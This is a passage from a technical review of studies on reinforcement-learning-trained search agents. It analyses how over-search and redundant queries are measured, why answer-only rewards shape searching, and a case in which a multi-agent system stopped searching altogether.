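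At least one of these faults occurred in 23.36 per cent of the 3B agent's trajectories. The agent repeated identical queries in at most that share of trajectories, and probably fewer, because the figure also includes trajectories whose only fault was an invalid search or no search. For the 7B agent, the same calculation from Wang and colleagues' recall figures gives a share with any fault of about 11 per cent.

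Trajectories with a fault did much worse. Recall here is the share of trajectories in which the retrieved text contained the correct answer.

| Agent | Trajectories | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | with a fault | 43.23% | 19.78% |
| 3B | without a fault | 64.48% | 52.04% |
| 7B | with a fault | 37.43% | 17.4% |
| 7B | without a fault | 67.92% | 56.90% |

These gaps are weaker evidence about duplicate queries than they seem, because the faulty group also includes trajectories without a search. Those trajectories retrieve nothing, so their recall is zero by definition, which lowers the group's average. Wang and colleagues also don't describe checking whether the model knew the answer when it didn't search. If they didn't check, a sensible decision to answer from memory counts as a fault, although the same decision would improve an agent's question-level ratio in SAAS.

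The 3B accuracy figures are also inconsistent. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall recall of 59.5 per cent, matching the paper's figure. The same calculation for exact match gives 44.5 per cent, but the paper reports 36.00 per cent. If that figure and the 19.78 per cent for trajectories with a fault are both right, the trajectories without a fault scored about 41 per cent, and the gap is around 21 points instead of 32.

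Wang and colleagues argue that the faults degrade the answers. But trouble finding an answer could easily be what causes the duplicates, with the agent repeating a query because the first attempt found nothing. *Agentic Search in the Wild* analyses more than 14 million real search requests from agents. In the sessions it labels declarative, which are mostly about looking up facts, about a third of follow-up queries repeated the previous one exactly or almost exactly, and it links these repeats to evidence that remained hard to find. Those agents weren't necessarily trained by reinforcement learning, so the figure can't be compared with the 23 per cent.

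The remedy in the Wang study was to train in two stages. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contains the correct answer, whatever the agent itself answers. In the second, it gets the reward only if its own answer exactly matches the correct one. For the 3B agent, the share of trajectories with a fault was 14.60 per cent after the first stage and 6.96 per cent after the second, compared with 23.36 per cent for ordinary training. Recall rose from 59.5 to 64.5 per cent, and exact match from 36.00 to 40.33. The first stage has to be short, because exact match collapsed after about 50 steps while recall kept improving.

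Penalizing the faults directly worked less well. With a deduction of 0.2 for any trajectory with a fault, only 5.09 per cent of trajectories had one after the first stage. But recall during training soon fell behind that of the version without the penalty, and the final average score was lower, at 0.347 compared with 0.363. Avoiding repeats evidently didn't teach the agent to write better queries. A lower share of faults also doesn't necessarily mean fewer searches, because an agent can reduce that share by searching on questions it used to answer from memory.

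### From 27 per cent to 2.3 per cent

The abstract of *HiPRAG* reports cutting the over-search rate from over 27 per cent in earlier systems to 2.3 per cent. The higher figure is the one *Search Wisely* reports for Search-R1 on four multi-hop question sets. The lower comes from HiPRAG's own test on seven question sets, so the difference between them can't show how much the new training helped.

Wu and colleagues trained two agents for each of six combinations of base model and training algorithm, one with HiPRAG's additional reward for good search decisions and one without it. They kept the output format and the test the same.

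| Base model | Algorithm | Rate without the added reward | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3B, instruction-tuned | PPO | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B, instruction-tuned | GRPO | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B, base | PPO | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B, instruction-tuned | PPO | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, instruction-tuned | GRPO | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, instruction-tuned | PPO | 7.6% | 6.2% |

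The best over-search rate, 2.3 per cent, should be compared with 5.2 per cent, a reduction of a little over half. In the other five pairs, the rate fell by between 0.6 and 4.3 percentage points. These comparisons are sound, at least for over-search as HiPRAG's test defines it.

The agent with a rate of 5.2 per cent has the same accuracy scores as an agent that HiPRAG describes elsewhere as trained with Search-R1's reward in the new output format, so the two are evidently the same agent. That makes three measurements of 7B agents trained roughly as Search-R1 was.

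| Study | Question sets | What the test does | Step-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Search Wisely* | four multi-hop | continues the transcript without the search | 27.7% |
| *SAAS* | all seven | asks the query alone and looks for the same core answer | 18.9% |
| *HiPRAG* | all seven | asks the query alone and looks for an equivalent statement | 5.2% |

The test used in *Search Wisely* explains why its figure is the highest better than its choice of questions does, because the test also flags redundant searches. In SAAS, Search-R1's rate averages 25 per cent over the single-hop sets and 14 per cent over the four multi-hop sets that *Search Wisely* used, so leaving out the single-hop questions should have lowered the *Search Wisely* figure.

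The Search-R1 agents also differed between papers. The one in *Search Wisely* made more searches than the question had hops on 51.2 per cent of MuSiQue questions. Every MuSiQue question has at least two hops, so the agent searched at least three times on each of these, and it averaged at least 1.5 searches per question even if it never searched on the others. The Search-R1 agent in SAAS averaged 1.38. Published versions of Search-R1 differ in their base model and training settings, so a baseline with that name may search a lot or a little. The gap is wider among 3B agents, where HiPRAG reports 2.45 searches per question for Search-R1 and SAAS reports 1.47.

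### Two measurements of HiPRAG

SAAS and HiPRAG report very different rates for the HiPRAG agent. SAAS found that 19.5 per cent of a 7B version's search steps looked for something the agent already knew, while HiPRAG reports 2.3 per cent for its GRPO version and 6.2 per cent for its PPO version. This is the hardest disagreement to explain, because both studies ask the model each query on its own and use the same seven question sets.

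Part of the gap between HiPRAG and SAAS comes from how they average. HiPRAG pools all the questions, so larger datasets count for more, while SAAS weights each dataset equally. With equal weighting, HiPRAG's two rates become 2.7 and 8.1 per cent, but most of the gap remains. It also appears within individual datasets such as TriviaQA, where HiPRAG reports 5.4 and 14.5 per cent for its two versions and SAAS reports 30.8 per cent.

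The instructions to the judge model probably matter more. HiPRAG's judge decides whether two statements mean the same thing and convey the same core information. SAAS's judge sees the query and decides whether two responses give the same core answer to it. Suppose the agent searches for the designer of the Sydney Opera House and concludes that Jørn Utzon, a Danish architect, won the commission in an international competition. From memory, the model just answers "Jørn Utzon". SAAS's judge should flag the search because the core answer is the same, but under HiPRAG's instructions a strict judge could decide that the two statements convey different information. Neither study ran both judges on the same transcripts, which would be an easy way to measure how much of the gap comes from the instructions.

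HiPRAG also trained its agent with the same kind of test it later used to measure its results. An agent trained on a test usually scores better on it than on a different one, for example because it has learned to write queries or conclusions that the judge is less likely to flag.

SAAS may also have tested the HiPRAG agent with a prompt it wasn't trained on. HiPRAG agents learn to write in marked steps, following a long prompt that specifies the format, but the only prompt for answering with search that SAAS prints is Search-R1's. If the researchers used that prompt for the HiPRAG agent too, it was working outside the format it had learned and may have behaved differently. SAAS doesn't state whether they trained their own HiPRAG agent or used the released one. The 3B version averaged a similar number of searches per question in both papers' tests, 1.75 in HiPRAG's and 1.89 in SAAS's, which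 gives some reassurance for that version at least.

For now, the rates support comparisons within a study much better than between studies. SAAS tested its finished 7B agents on the same questions with the same judge, so their rates can be compared. However, the difference between the GRPO agent and Search-R1 can't be attributed to a particular training choice. The GRPO agent's reward gave partial credit for overlapping words and it was allowed five searches, while Search-R1's original recipe has an exact-match reward and a limit of four. The comparison between Search-R1 and R1-Searcher in *Search Wisely* has the same limitation.

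No study has established what share of searches is unnecessary. The question-level result is the most reliable, because an agent that searches on every question must be searching on some it could answer alone, however strictly its knowledge is judged.

### Mistakes from not searching

HiPRAG also measured under-search, which matters when judging a habit of always searching. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, checked the facts and logic of each step where an agent relied on its own knowledge. It found errors in 33.9 to 57.6 per cent of those steps in the six agents without the added reward.

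These rates don't show whether under-search is several times more common than over-search in these agents. The under-search rate is a share of the steps without a search, the over-search rate is a share of the steps with one, and HiPRAG doesn't report how many steps of each kind there were. Some of the under-search rates may be calculated from very few steps. On Bamboogle, for example, one 3B agent had an under-search rate of zero and another had a rate of 32.2 per cent.

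Still, between a third and more than half of the steps where the agent chose to rely on its memory contained a mistake. Small models like these are poor judges of what they know. Searching every time is a crude solution, but it prevents some errors.

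## How does needless searching change during training?

The habit of searching on every question forms early. *SAAS* trained an agent "from scratch", presumably from an ordinary language model with no search training, and rewarded it only for its answers. At first, some of the agent's trajectories contained no search. By step 50, almost all contained at least one. (A training step is one round of attempts followed by an update to the model.) *SAAS* lists a batch of 512 questions per step. If this run used the same setting, the agent had attempted about 25,600 questions by then, or 15 per cent of the usual training set.

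Redundant searching took longer to develop. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose throughout training and eventually approached 50 per cent.

### Why the same paper reports both 50 and 15 per cent

After training, the GRPO agents in SAAS have step-level over-search rates of only 13 to 16 per cent on the memory test, which doesn't measure redundancy.

If an agent finds an obscure singer's birthplace and then searches for it again in different words, its step-level rate is zero and its redundant share is 50 per cent. If an agent looks up one fact it knows and one it doesn't, then answers, its step-level rate is 50 per cent and its redundant share is zero.

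It doesn't take many extra searches to reach 50 per cent. If the first search finds the evidence and the agent makes $n$ searches in total, the redundant share is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is zero for one search, 50 per cent for two and 67 per cent for three. The finished 3B agent averaged 1.86 searches on NQ, where most questions need only one fact. If its first search usually found that fact, nearly half of its searches on NQ were redundant, even though it made less than one extra search per question.

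The two figures probably don't describe the same searches, because the 50 per cent comes from a training run and the step-level rates come from agents that had finished training and were answering test questions. If they did, between 50 and about 65 per cent of the searches would be needless by at least one of the two tests, depending on how many were needless by both.

### Redundancy before training and after

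Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, measured something similar in a 3B Qwen2.5 model that they trained with Search-R1's recipe. They tested the model before training and after 300, 600 and 900 steps. Each time, it made five attempts at each of 700 questions, 100 from each of the seven usual sets.

The agent was considered to have its evidence once a search first returned a passage containing the correct answer. Before training, among the trajectories that found such a passage and ended in a correct answer, 26.8 per cent of the model's own text belonged to later searches. This share dipped to 26.4 per cent, then rose to 32.9 per cent by the end of training.

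Before any reinforcement learning, late searches already took up more than a quarter of the model's text. Training added about 6 percentage points, which suggests that it mainly strengthened an existing habit. The SAAS curve also rises, but the size of its increase isn't comparable because it measures the number of searches instead of the amount of text.

Even the 6-point rise may not be entirely due to redundancy. The late-search share goes up if the model's final answers get shorter, because the remaining text then makes up more of the total. As the agent improves, its successful trajectories may also include harder questions that take more searches. And a passage can contain the correct answer without supporting it. If a question asks which city an architect was born in, a passage about an exhibition in that city would count as the evidence, and the search that found the birthplace would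 count as late.

### More searches, but not necessarily more needless ones

The number of searches is easier to record than redundancy, and it usually rises during training. In Jin and colleagues' original Search-R1 experiments, the 7B base model made more valid searches as training went on. During the first 100 steps, its responses became much shorter as it dropped filler words, and its reward rose slightly. Its responses then grew longer, mostly because each search added retrieved passages. Reward rose substantially in this later phase, so many of the added searches were probably useful.

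Some of the increase may come from fewer failed queries rather than more attempts to search. The curve counts only valid searches, those the program can run, and a base model first has to learn to write queries in the right format. In their *AutoSearch* paper, Sun and colleagues found that a Search-R1 agent was slow to reach the point where nearly all its actions were valid. It also made few searches early in training and substantially more later, as did a StepSearch agent.

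Agents that write weak queries tend to search more, and training can make queries weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested four training algorithms, and with three of them, the agents' queries retrieved less of the needed evidence after training than before. The extra searches aren't redundant while the agent still lacks that evidence.

Redundancy can also rise while the number of searches stays the same. Suppose an agent makes two searches per question throughout training. Early on, it needs both because its first query usually fails. Later, its first query usually succeeds, but it still makes the second. The redundant share of searches has risen from zero to nearly 50 per cent because the agent got better at writing queries.

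In *HiPRAG*, Wu and colleagues also plotted the share of all reasoning steps that include a search. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 3 billion parameters. The Llama model started with more steps that relied on its own knowledge. After training, it still made more mistakes on such steps, with an under-search rate of 49.7 per cent compared with 38.1 per cent for Qwen. Its over-search rate was also slightly higher.

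These curves show that the starting model influences how an agent searches, but they are weak evidence about answer-only training because both agents also received HiPRAG's reward for good search decisions. The share of steps that are searches can also rise without any extra searches. For example, if an agent goes from two searches and two memory steps to just two searches, the share rises from 50 to 100 per cent.

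None of these studies plots duplicate queries over training. The closest evidence is a practitioner's account of their own training runs in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026). Verma trained a 4B search agent with several rewards and penalties, then repeated the run with only F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference. The second agent made far more searches than its questions needed. Many of its queries were redundant or nearly identical, and its accuracy didn't rise with the extra searches. Verma stopped the run at around step 600. This fits the rise in redundancy that SAAS reports, but Verma doesn't give counts at successive checkpoints, so we can't tell when the repetition started or how fast it grew.

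### Questions that stop needing a search

A search can also become unnecessary while the agent's searching stays the same, because the model becomes able to answer the question without it. SAAS reports that the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7 per cent at step 100 to 24.3 per cent at step 300. This rise moved the search boundary, which is the line between questions that need a search and questions that don't.

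To see how this affects the measurements, let $a_t$ be the share of questions the model can answer alone at step $t$, and let $r_t$ be the question-level over-search ratio, the share of those questions on which it searches anyway. The share of all questions with an unnecessary search is then

$$u_t = a_t \times r_t$$

For an agent that searches on every question, the question-level ratio $r_t$ is 100 per cent at both steps. But $u_t$, the share of questions on which the agent wastes searches, rises from 12.7 to 24.3 per cent, even though its behaviour has not changed. The question-level ratio alone would not show this increase.

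It is less clear why the model could answer more questions. It may have learned to express what it already knew in a form that the scoring accepts. This is more likely than memorizing the answers from repeated questions, because the training settings in SAAS specify a single pass through the data, about 330 steps.

A model's exact-match score can change a lot even when its knowledge doesn't. Jin and colleagues' untrained 3B model gave an exactly matching answer to 13.4 per cent of questions when asked directly, but to only 1.5 per cent when asked to reason first. Reinforcement learning without a search engine raised the score to 22.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues' search agent shows a similar effect. Its exact-match score rose from 14.0 to 37.4 per cent during training, but their figures imply a rise from only about 32 to 39 per cent under a more lenient rule, which accepts a longer response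 that contains the answer.

A search becomes unnecessary once the model can earn the reward without it, whether the model learned a new fact or learned to properly state one it already knew. A shift in the boundary between necessary and unnecessary searches therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has gained knowledge.

The size of the shift is also uncertain. SAAS describes the curve only from step 100, and the 12.7 per cent there is lower than the untrained models' scores elsewhere in the paper. Without search, the 3B model answered 21.6 per cent of NQ questions and 23.6 per cent of HotpotQA questions, and the 7B model did better. The boundary test may have been stricter, or early training may have made the agent worse at answering alone, in which case some of the later rise was a recovery. SAAS doesn't specify whether the figures come from the run with answer-only rewards or from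 one that also penalized searches. This matters because a penalty would itself push the model towards answering from memory.

Liu and colleagues provide some independent evidence that training can make an agent rely more on memory. They measured the share of correct answers for which the agent had retrieved a passage containing the answer. This share fell from 88.3 per cent before training to 71.8 per cent afterwards on MuSiQue, and from 84.0 to 42.9 per cent on Bamboogle. However, Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and the share barely changed over all seven question sets, from 75.0 to 76.9 per cent. The trained agent also found a passage containing the answer less often on both MuSiQue and Bamboogle. It may have searched on many of these questions, found nothing useful, and then answered correctly from memory.

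### An agent that stopped searching

Rewarding only correct final answers can also eliminate searching altogether. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a system in which one 4B Qwen3 model plays several roles. A Leader divides the question into smaller tasks, Searchers look up information and write reports, and an Answerer gives the final answer. In one version, the Searchers' reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

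Sun and colleagues tested this version on the same 1,000 questions every 100 steps. The last column of the table shows the share of correct answers divided by the share of attempts that produced an answer.

| Step | Attempts without any search | Correct | Attempts that produced an answer | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 27.0% | 64.8% | 42% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 30.9% | 78.8% | 39% |
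| 300 | 0.5% | 26.0% | 49.9% | 52% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 21.8% | 99.3% | 22% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 19.2% | 99.5% | 19% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the system went from searching on almost every question to never searching, and it didn't start again. The final version made no searches in 20,000 attempts at the test questions, but its Searchers still wrote reports, without any retrieved evidence, in 99.5 per cent of those attempts.

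Judging from the table, training may have favoured skipping the search because those attempts were much more likely to finish. At step 300, half of the attempts ended without an answer and so counted as wrong. If the model happened to know the answer, an attempt that skipped searching scored higher than attempts that searched and never finished. Overall the system did worse, because it finished almost every question but got far fewer of its answers right. Sun and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, so this remains a guess.

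The Leader even had an incentive to keep the searches going, since up to a tenth of its reward depended on how many steps included a search. But training compares attempts at the same question. Once none of those attempts included a search, they all got a bonus of zero, so the bonus could no longer make one attempt score higher than another.

The reward for the Searchers seems to have caused the collapse. The collapsed system averaged 17.8 per cent on the seven test sets, compared with 28.6 per cent before training. A version that trained the Leader and Answerer in the same way but gave the Searchers no direct training scored 29.8 per cent. These are single training runs, and another run might collapse at a different point or not at all.

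The result shows that the curves in SAAS aren't inevitable, though it doesn't contradict them. In SAAS, an answer-only reward turned a Qwen3 model of the same size into an agent that searched on every question. The two systems divide up the work differently, and a single agent can observe directly how its own searches lead to an answer. The collapsed system of Sun and colleagues used the usual E5 retriever, so its search engine wasn't useless, unlike that of the agent that stopped searching when its engine returned random passages.

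Step numbers are a poor measure of how quickly either change happened. Each step in *MultiAgent-OPD* covered 32 questions, so by step 400 the system had attempted about 12,800, roughly half as many as the SAAS agent would have attempted by step 50.

In the collapse, the agent stopped making searches it needed, but only the accuracy shows this. The collapse would look like a complete success on the over-search measures, because the question-level ratio fell to zero and a step-level test would have no searches to flag.

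### What to record at each checkpoint

Researchers could separate these changes by recording a few more things during training, most of which need only extra test runs on saved checkpoints.

| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Results on one fixed set of questions | Whether the agent changed, or only the questions in the training batch |
| Accuracy with search switched off | How far the search boundary has moved |
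| Question-level over-search ratio | Whether the agent searches on questions it can answer alone |
| Step-level rate from a memory test | How many individual searches look up known facts |
| Share of searches after sufficient evidence | Whether the agent fails to stop |
| Numbers of valid, malformed and near-duplicate queries | Why the number of searches changed |
| Accuracy with search, and share of attempts that finish | Whether a fall in searching did harm |

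The question-level ratio is worth calculating twice, once for the questions the model can answer at that checkpoint and once for those it could answer before training. The second set of questions is fixed, so a change in its ratio must come from the agent's behaviour and not from a change in which questions are counted.

Testing an agent with search switched off can underestimate what it knows, because an agent that has always searched during training may respond badly to a prompt that doesn't offer a search engine. Researchers should also score the answers both strictly and leniently, to separate changes in what the agent knows from changes in how it formats its answers.

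Researchers who save complete transcripts can apply a better test later. Verma recommends recording every query, the documents it returned, the similarity between queries, and whether the agent changed its query after a failed search. With these records, a researcher could distinguish a repeated query from a second attempt to find what the first query missed.

The question set also has to be large. Verma calculates that an accuracy near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. The question-level ratio uses only the questions that the model can answer without searching, which were 12.7 per cent of the total in SAAS at step 100. At that rate, a set of 500 leaves about 64 questions and a margin of about 12 points. Reducing the margin to 4.4 points would take a set of roughly 3,900.

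## Why does rewarding only the final answer produce needless searches?

Rewarding correct final answers led one 4B model to search on every question and another never to search. The simplest explanation that fits both results is that training favours searching as long as attempts with a search are right more often than attempts without one, and that a correct answer then earns the same reward after one search or four. Several features of the training determine how much an agent over-searches. Researchers have tested some of these in experiments, but the case for others is mostly arithmetic or inference.

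### Searching is free

The Search-R1 reward does not depend on the number of searches, so an extra search does not lower the reward if the answer is still right. Only experiments can show whether this changes the agent's behaviour.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) compared training on final correctness alone with training on a more balanced reward. The balanced reward cut unnecessary tool calls by 66.7 per cent in a 7B model and by 60.7 per cent in a 32B model without reducing accuracy, so most of those calls were evidently not helping. The paper describes this as a causal link between the reward and the overuse, and changing the reward did change the behaviour. However, a reward that favours fewer calls should reduce them whatever their origin. In the 3B model that Liu and colleagues trained, late searches already made up more than a quarter of the text in successful attempts before any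 reinforcement learning. The lack of a penalty for searching therefore better explains why the habit persists through training than how it began.

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that extra searches can be worthless to the agent. It compares two agents trained from the same 8B Llama model, one with GRPO and the other with Reinforce++, another algorithm that needs no critic. The two runs earned similar rewards, but the GRPO agent searched more often. Its average accuracy on three question sets was only slightly higher, at 59.0 per cent compared with 58.9. It did better on Bamboogle and worse on the two sets used in training, so the additional searches may have helped with unfamiliar questions.

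GiGPO, one of the algorithms that Zhao and colleagues compared, discounts later rewards, so each extra search slightly reduces the value of the final reward. They think this explains why GiGPO agents search less. With a limit of 32 searches, these agents averaged about four per question, half as many as the Search-R1 agents. But Tree-GRPO agents also averaged about four, and Zhao and colleagues don't attribute that to discounting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discounting.

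### Five attempts at one question

A hypothetical example shows what the agent can learn from the reward under GRPO. Suppose the model makes five attempts at the same question. In two it answers from memory, and one of those answers is correct. In the other three it searches once, twice and four times, and answers correctly each time.

| Attempt | Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
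| 1 | 0 | right | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | wrong | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | right | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | right | 1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | right | 1 | +0.5 |

The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = +0.5, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2. (Some researchers use the sample standard deviation instead, as Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, do. The advantages are then about +0.45 and −1.79, which changes nothing important.)

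The attempts with a search have an average advantage of +0.5, and those without one average −0.75. Training on this group makes searching more likely, even though the model could answer from memory half the time. The attempt with four searches gets the same advantage as the attempt with one.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for attempts that did or didn't retrieve the answer. The algebra works for any division of a group into two parts. If a share $p$ of the $n$ attempts included a search, the total advantage of those attempts is

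$$\sum_{i\,:\,\text{searched}} A_i = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\Delta$ is the accuracy of the attempts with a search minus the accuracy of those without. In the example, $\Delta$ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the total is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.5, or +0.5 for each of the three attempts.

The coefficient of $\Delta$ is positive, so training favors searching whenever it improves accuracy within the group. If the attempts that search are always right, answering from memory can at best match their accuracy.

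If all five attempts are right, the mean reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training on that question doesn't discourage the attempt with four searches, even though an attempt with none was also right. At the end of the Search-R1 run that Liu and colleagues analysed, about 75 per cent of the groups had no variation in reward, because their attempts all succeeded or all failed. Every attempt is especially likely to succeed on questions the model knows well, which are also the questions where a search is least necessary.

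Rewarding only the final answer therefore discourages skipping a needed search more than it discourages making a needless one. When the answer isn't in the model's memory, attempts without a search fail, and training makes them less likely. When it is, attempts with and without a search usually both succeed, so training favors neither. Training favors answering from memory only when searching leads the model to a wrong answer.

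Once the agent searches almost every time, it also has few chances to learn that it can answer without searching. If 99 per cent of attempts include a search, only about 5 per cent of groups of five contain at least one attempt without a search. This would help explain why the agent in *SAAS* kept searching on every question while the share it could answer without searching grew. No experiment has tested this directly, for example by preventing searches in some attempts in each group while leaving the reward unchanged.

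### Does shared credit reinforce redundant searches?

In the example, all four queries in the fifth attempt get an advantage of +0.5, including any that the agent wrote after it had found the evidence it needed. *PiCA* (2026) describes this as mistakenly giving answer rewards to redundant queries, and *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about distracting search rounds. Both describe the algorithm accurately, but their descriptions don't imply that redundant searching becomes more common.

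After its first search, the agent stops and answers in the third attempt, but searches again in the fourth and fifth. All three attempts get +0.5, so training pushes up the probabilities of both stopping and continuing. These pushes compete because the two probabilities must add up to 1. If both choices lead to a right answer equally often, the pushes cancel on average, and the agent drifts one way or the other by chance. Shared credit alone therefore explains why training fails to remove redundant searches, but not why they should steadily increase.

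Needless searches can increase if an extra search sometimes turns a failed attempt into a correct answer. Suppose the first search finds the evidence for 80 per cent of questions, and a second search finds it for half of the rest. Always searching twice then adds 10 percentage points of accuracy. An agent that can't tell whether its evidence is sufficient will learn to search twice on every question, and four out of five of its second searches will be redundant. This explanation requires both that the searches in an attempt share credit for the answer and that the agent is poor at judging whether it has enough evidence.

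Liu and colleagues' token counts for their 3B agent are the most direct measurement of where the credit goes. Searches made after the agent had retrieved the answer took up 24 per cent of the text in all correct attempts before training and 29 per cent at the end. (These figures are lower than the 26.8 and 32.9 per cent in the previous section because they include correct attempts that never retrieved the answer.) All of this text gets positive credit when a group contains both right and wrong answers. The counts don't separate these mixed groups from the rest, so they show how much text could have received misplaced credit, not how much did.

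Rewarding only the final answer also penalizes useful searches, and this mistake is at least as large as rewarding useless ones. Between 38 and 51 per cent of the text for searches up to the first one that found the answer was in attempts that ended with a wrong answer, so training would make those searches less likely. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 43.97 per cent of the penalized intermediate steps of a 7B agent were probably correct. It counts a step as probably correct if every document the step returned also appeared in a successful attempt at the same question. A repeated query can pass that test, so the figure may include some searches that deserved no credit. Still, the agent has little chance to learn which searches are useful when training makes both mistakes often.

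Two experiments show that an agent's performance depends on which searches get credit. Liu and colleagues adjusted each token's advantage by at most 10 per cent, favouring searches that found the answer and slightly penalising later ones. The 3B agent's average exact-match score rose from 37.4 to 43.1 per cent, and the share of questions for which it retrieved the answer rose from 45.8 to 64.7 per cent. When they stopped distinguishing the useful searches from the later ones, the exact-match score fell by 2.75 points and the retrieval share by 10.9 points.

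Huang and colleagues gave a 4B agent extra credit for retrieving evidence it didn't yet have. In one version, they added the credit to the reward for the whole attempt, and in the other, they gave it only to the query that found the evidence. Average F1 was 51.25 with the answer reward alone, 52.64 with credit for the whole attempt, and 54.34 with credit for the query. Both versions rewarded the same evidence, so the difference between them comes from how the credit entered the update.

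Both experiments measured gains in accuracy and evidence, which can improve even if the agent makes just as many redundant searches. A more direct test would use the method in *BranPO* (2026). BranPO takes a correct attempt that was longer than the average correct attempt in its group, returns to the agent's second-to-last response, and tries a different continuation from there. If this reaches a correct answer in fewer steps, the original extra step was redundant, and BranPO removes its credit. Researchers could run the same check during ordinary training without removing the credit and see whether redundant steps become more frequent.

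A result from Zhao and colleagues counts against a simple version of the shared-credit argument. At each step of trained agents' transcripts, they had the untrained model write the next query from the same history. With Search-R1 training, which shares credit across the whole attempt, 4.2 per cent of the documents an agent retrieved overlapped with earlier ones, compared with 7.9 per cent for the untrained model's queries. With IGPO, which scores each step by how much more probable it makes the correct answer, the overlap was 40.2 per cent, compared with 36.0 for the untrained model. Repetition can evidently be low under shared credit and high when each step is scored separately. However, low overlap doesn't rule out redundant searches, because an agent can retrieve new documents about something it has already settled.

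The reward discourages extra searches that turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but not those that leave the answer correct. *KnowGPO* includes a case in which a GRPO agent reached the correct answer, continued for four more turns, and replaced it with a wrong one. GRPO would give that attempt a negative advantage if another attempt in its group was correct.

### When the recipe pays for searching

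Some recipes reward searching itself. R1-Searcher has two training stages. In the first, which uses 350 questions, an attempt earns 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for following the required format. The answer doesn't count, so a correctly formatted attempt can earn the full reward with an irrelevant search and a wrong answer. In the second stage, which uses about 8,100 questions, Song and colleagues drop the search reward and score the answer by F1, with a penalty of 2 for breaking the format.

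They included the first stage because a Llama model trained without it answered directly instead of searching. An answer reward can reinforce successful searches only if the model makes some. Jin and colleagues ran into the same problem with a 7B model specialized for reasoning, which rarely managed to start a search early in training. With PPO it learned slowly, and with GRPO its training collapsed, leaving an average score of 0.100 compared with 0.420 for an ordinary base model of the same size.

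Rewarding an agent for searching at least once could plausibly teach it to search on every question, but it gives the agent no reason to search twice. A comparison in *R1-Searcher++* (2025) suggests that this reward isn't the main cause of over-search. R1-Searcher, which received the reward in its first training stage, averaged 2.30 searches per question over four question sets. Search-R1 averaged 3.42, so an agent can search a lot without ever being rewarded for it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of R1-Searcher's first stage, because the two recipes also differ in their algorithm, questions and answer reward.

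Rewarding individual steps can encourage needless searches even more, because each additional search is another chance to earn reward. With a limit of four searches, Zhao and colleagues' IGPO agent averaged 2.99 per question, while the Search-R1 agent trained from the same 8B model averaged 1.72. The researchers suggest that when an attempt ends in a wrong answer, the step rewards dominate the update and train the model to search more. The two agents were about equally accurate, at 49.1 per cent for IGPO and 49.5 per cent for Search-R1.

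### Questions that mostly need a search

The accuracy gained from searching depends on the training questions. Search-R1 trains on NQ and HotpotQA, where the 7B model scored 18 and 19 points higher, respectively, after training with a search engine than after training without one. Always searching is usually a good choice on such questions if the agent has no better way to decide whether to search.

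The choice of training questions can encourage searching further. Song and colleagues left out questions that a 7B model with a search engine got right in fewer than ten attempts. These probably included many that the model could have answered without searching. Huang and colleagues generated 14,000 training questions, 82 per cent of which require two or more hops. They also had a language model describe the starting person or thing without naming it, which makes the questions even harder to answer from memory.

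Song and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by replacing the hardest questions, which had needed more than 20 attempts, with questions of medium difficulty. The agent trained with the hardest questions searched more during training and was about 2 points more accurate afterwards. But the searches were counted during training on two different sets of questions, and harder questions may simply need more searches. The counts don't show whether the agent would also search more on easy questions.

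None of these studies tested this by varying the share of training questions that the model can answer without searching, then counting the searches on a fixed test set of such questions. The contribution of the training questions is therefore still an inference, though a likely one. The worked example suggests that adding easy questions might not help much without a change to the reward, because groups in which every attempt succeeds would still produce no update.

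### What the search engine teaches

The best experimental evidence that answer rewards control searching comes from Jin and colleagues' comparison of search engines. They trained the same 7B base model with PPO four times, using the same copy of Wikipedia but a different source of search results each time: random passages, BM25, the E5 retriever with fast approximate search, and E5 with exact search. Recall in the table measures how well each one found the needed information.

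| Search engine | Recall | Average exact match | Searching during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0% | 24.1% | soon stopped |
| BM25 | 17.6% | 35.2% | gradually increased |
| E5, approximate | 26.1% | 37.9% | settled at a moderate level |
| E5, exact | 30.4% | 43.0% | settled at a moderate level |

All four runs used the same reward, yet the agents learned very different behaviors. Searching for random passages even put the agent at a slight disadvantage, because each search used up one of its few actions.

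However, the experiment doesn't measure needless searches. The BM25 agent searched most, but poor results from earlier searches may have justified many of its later ones.

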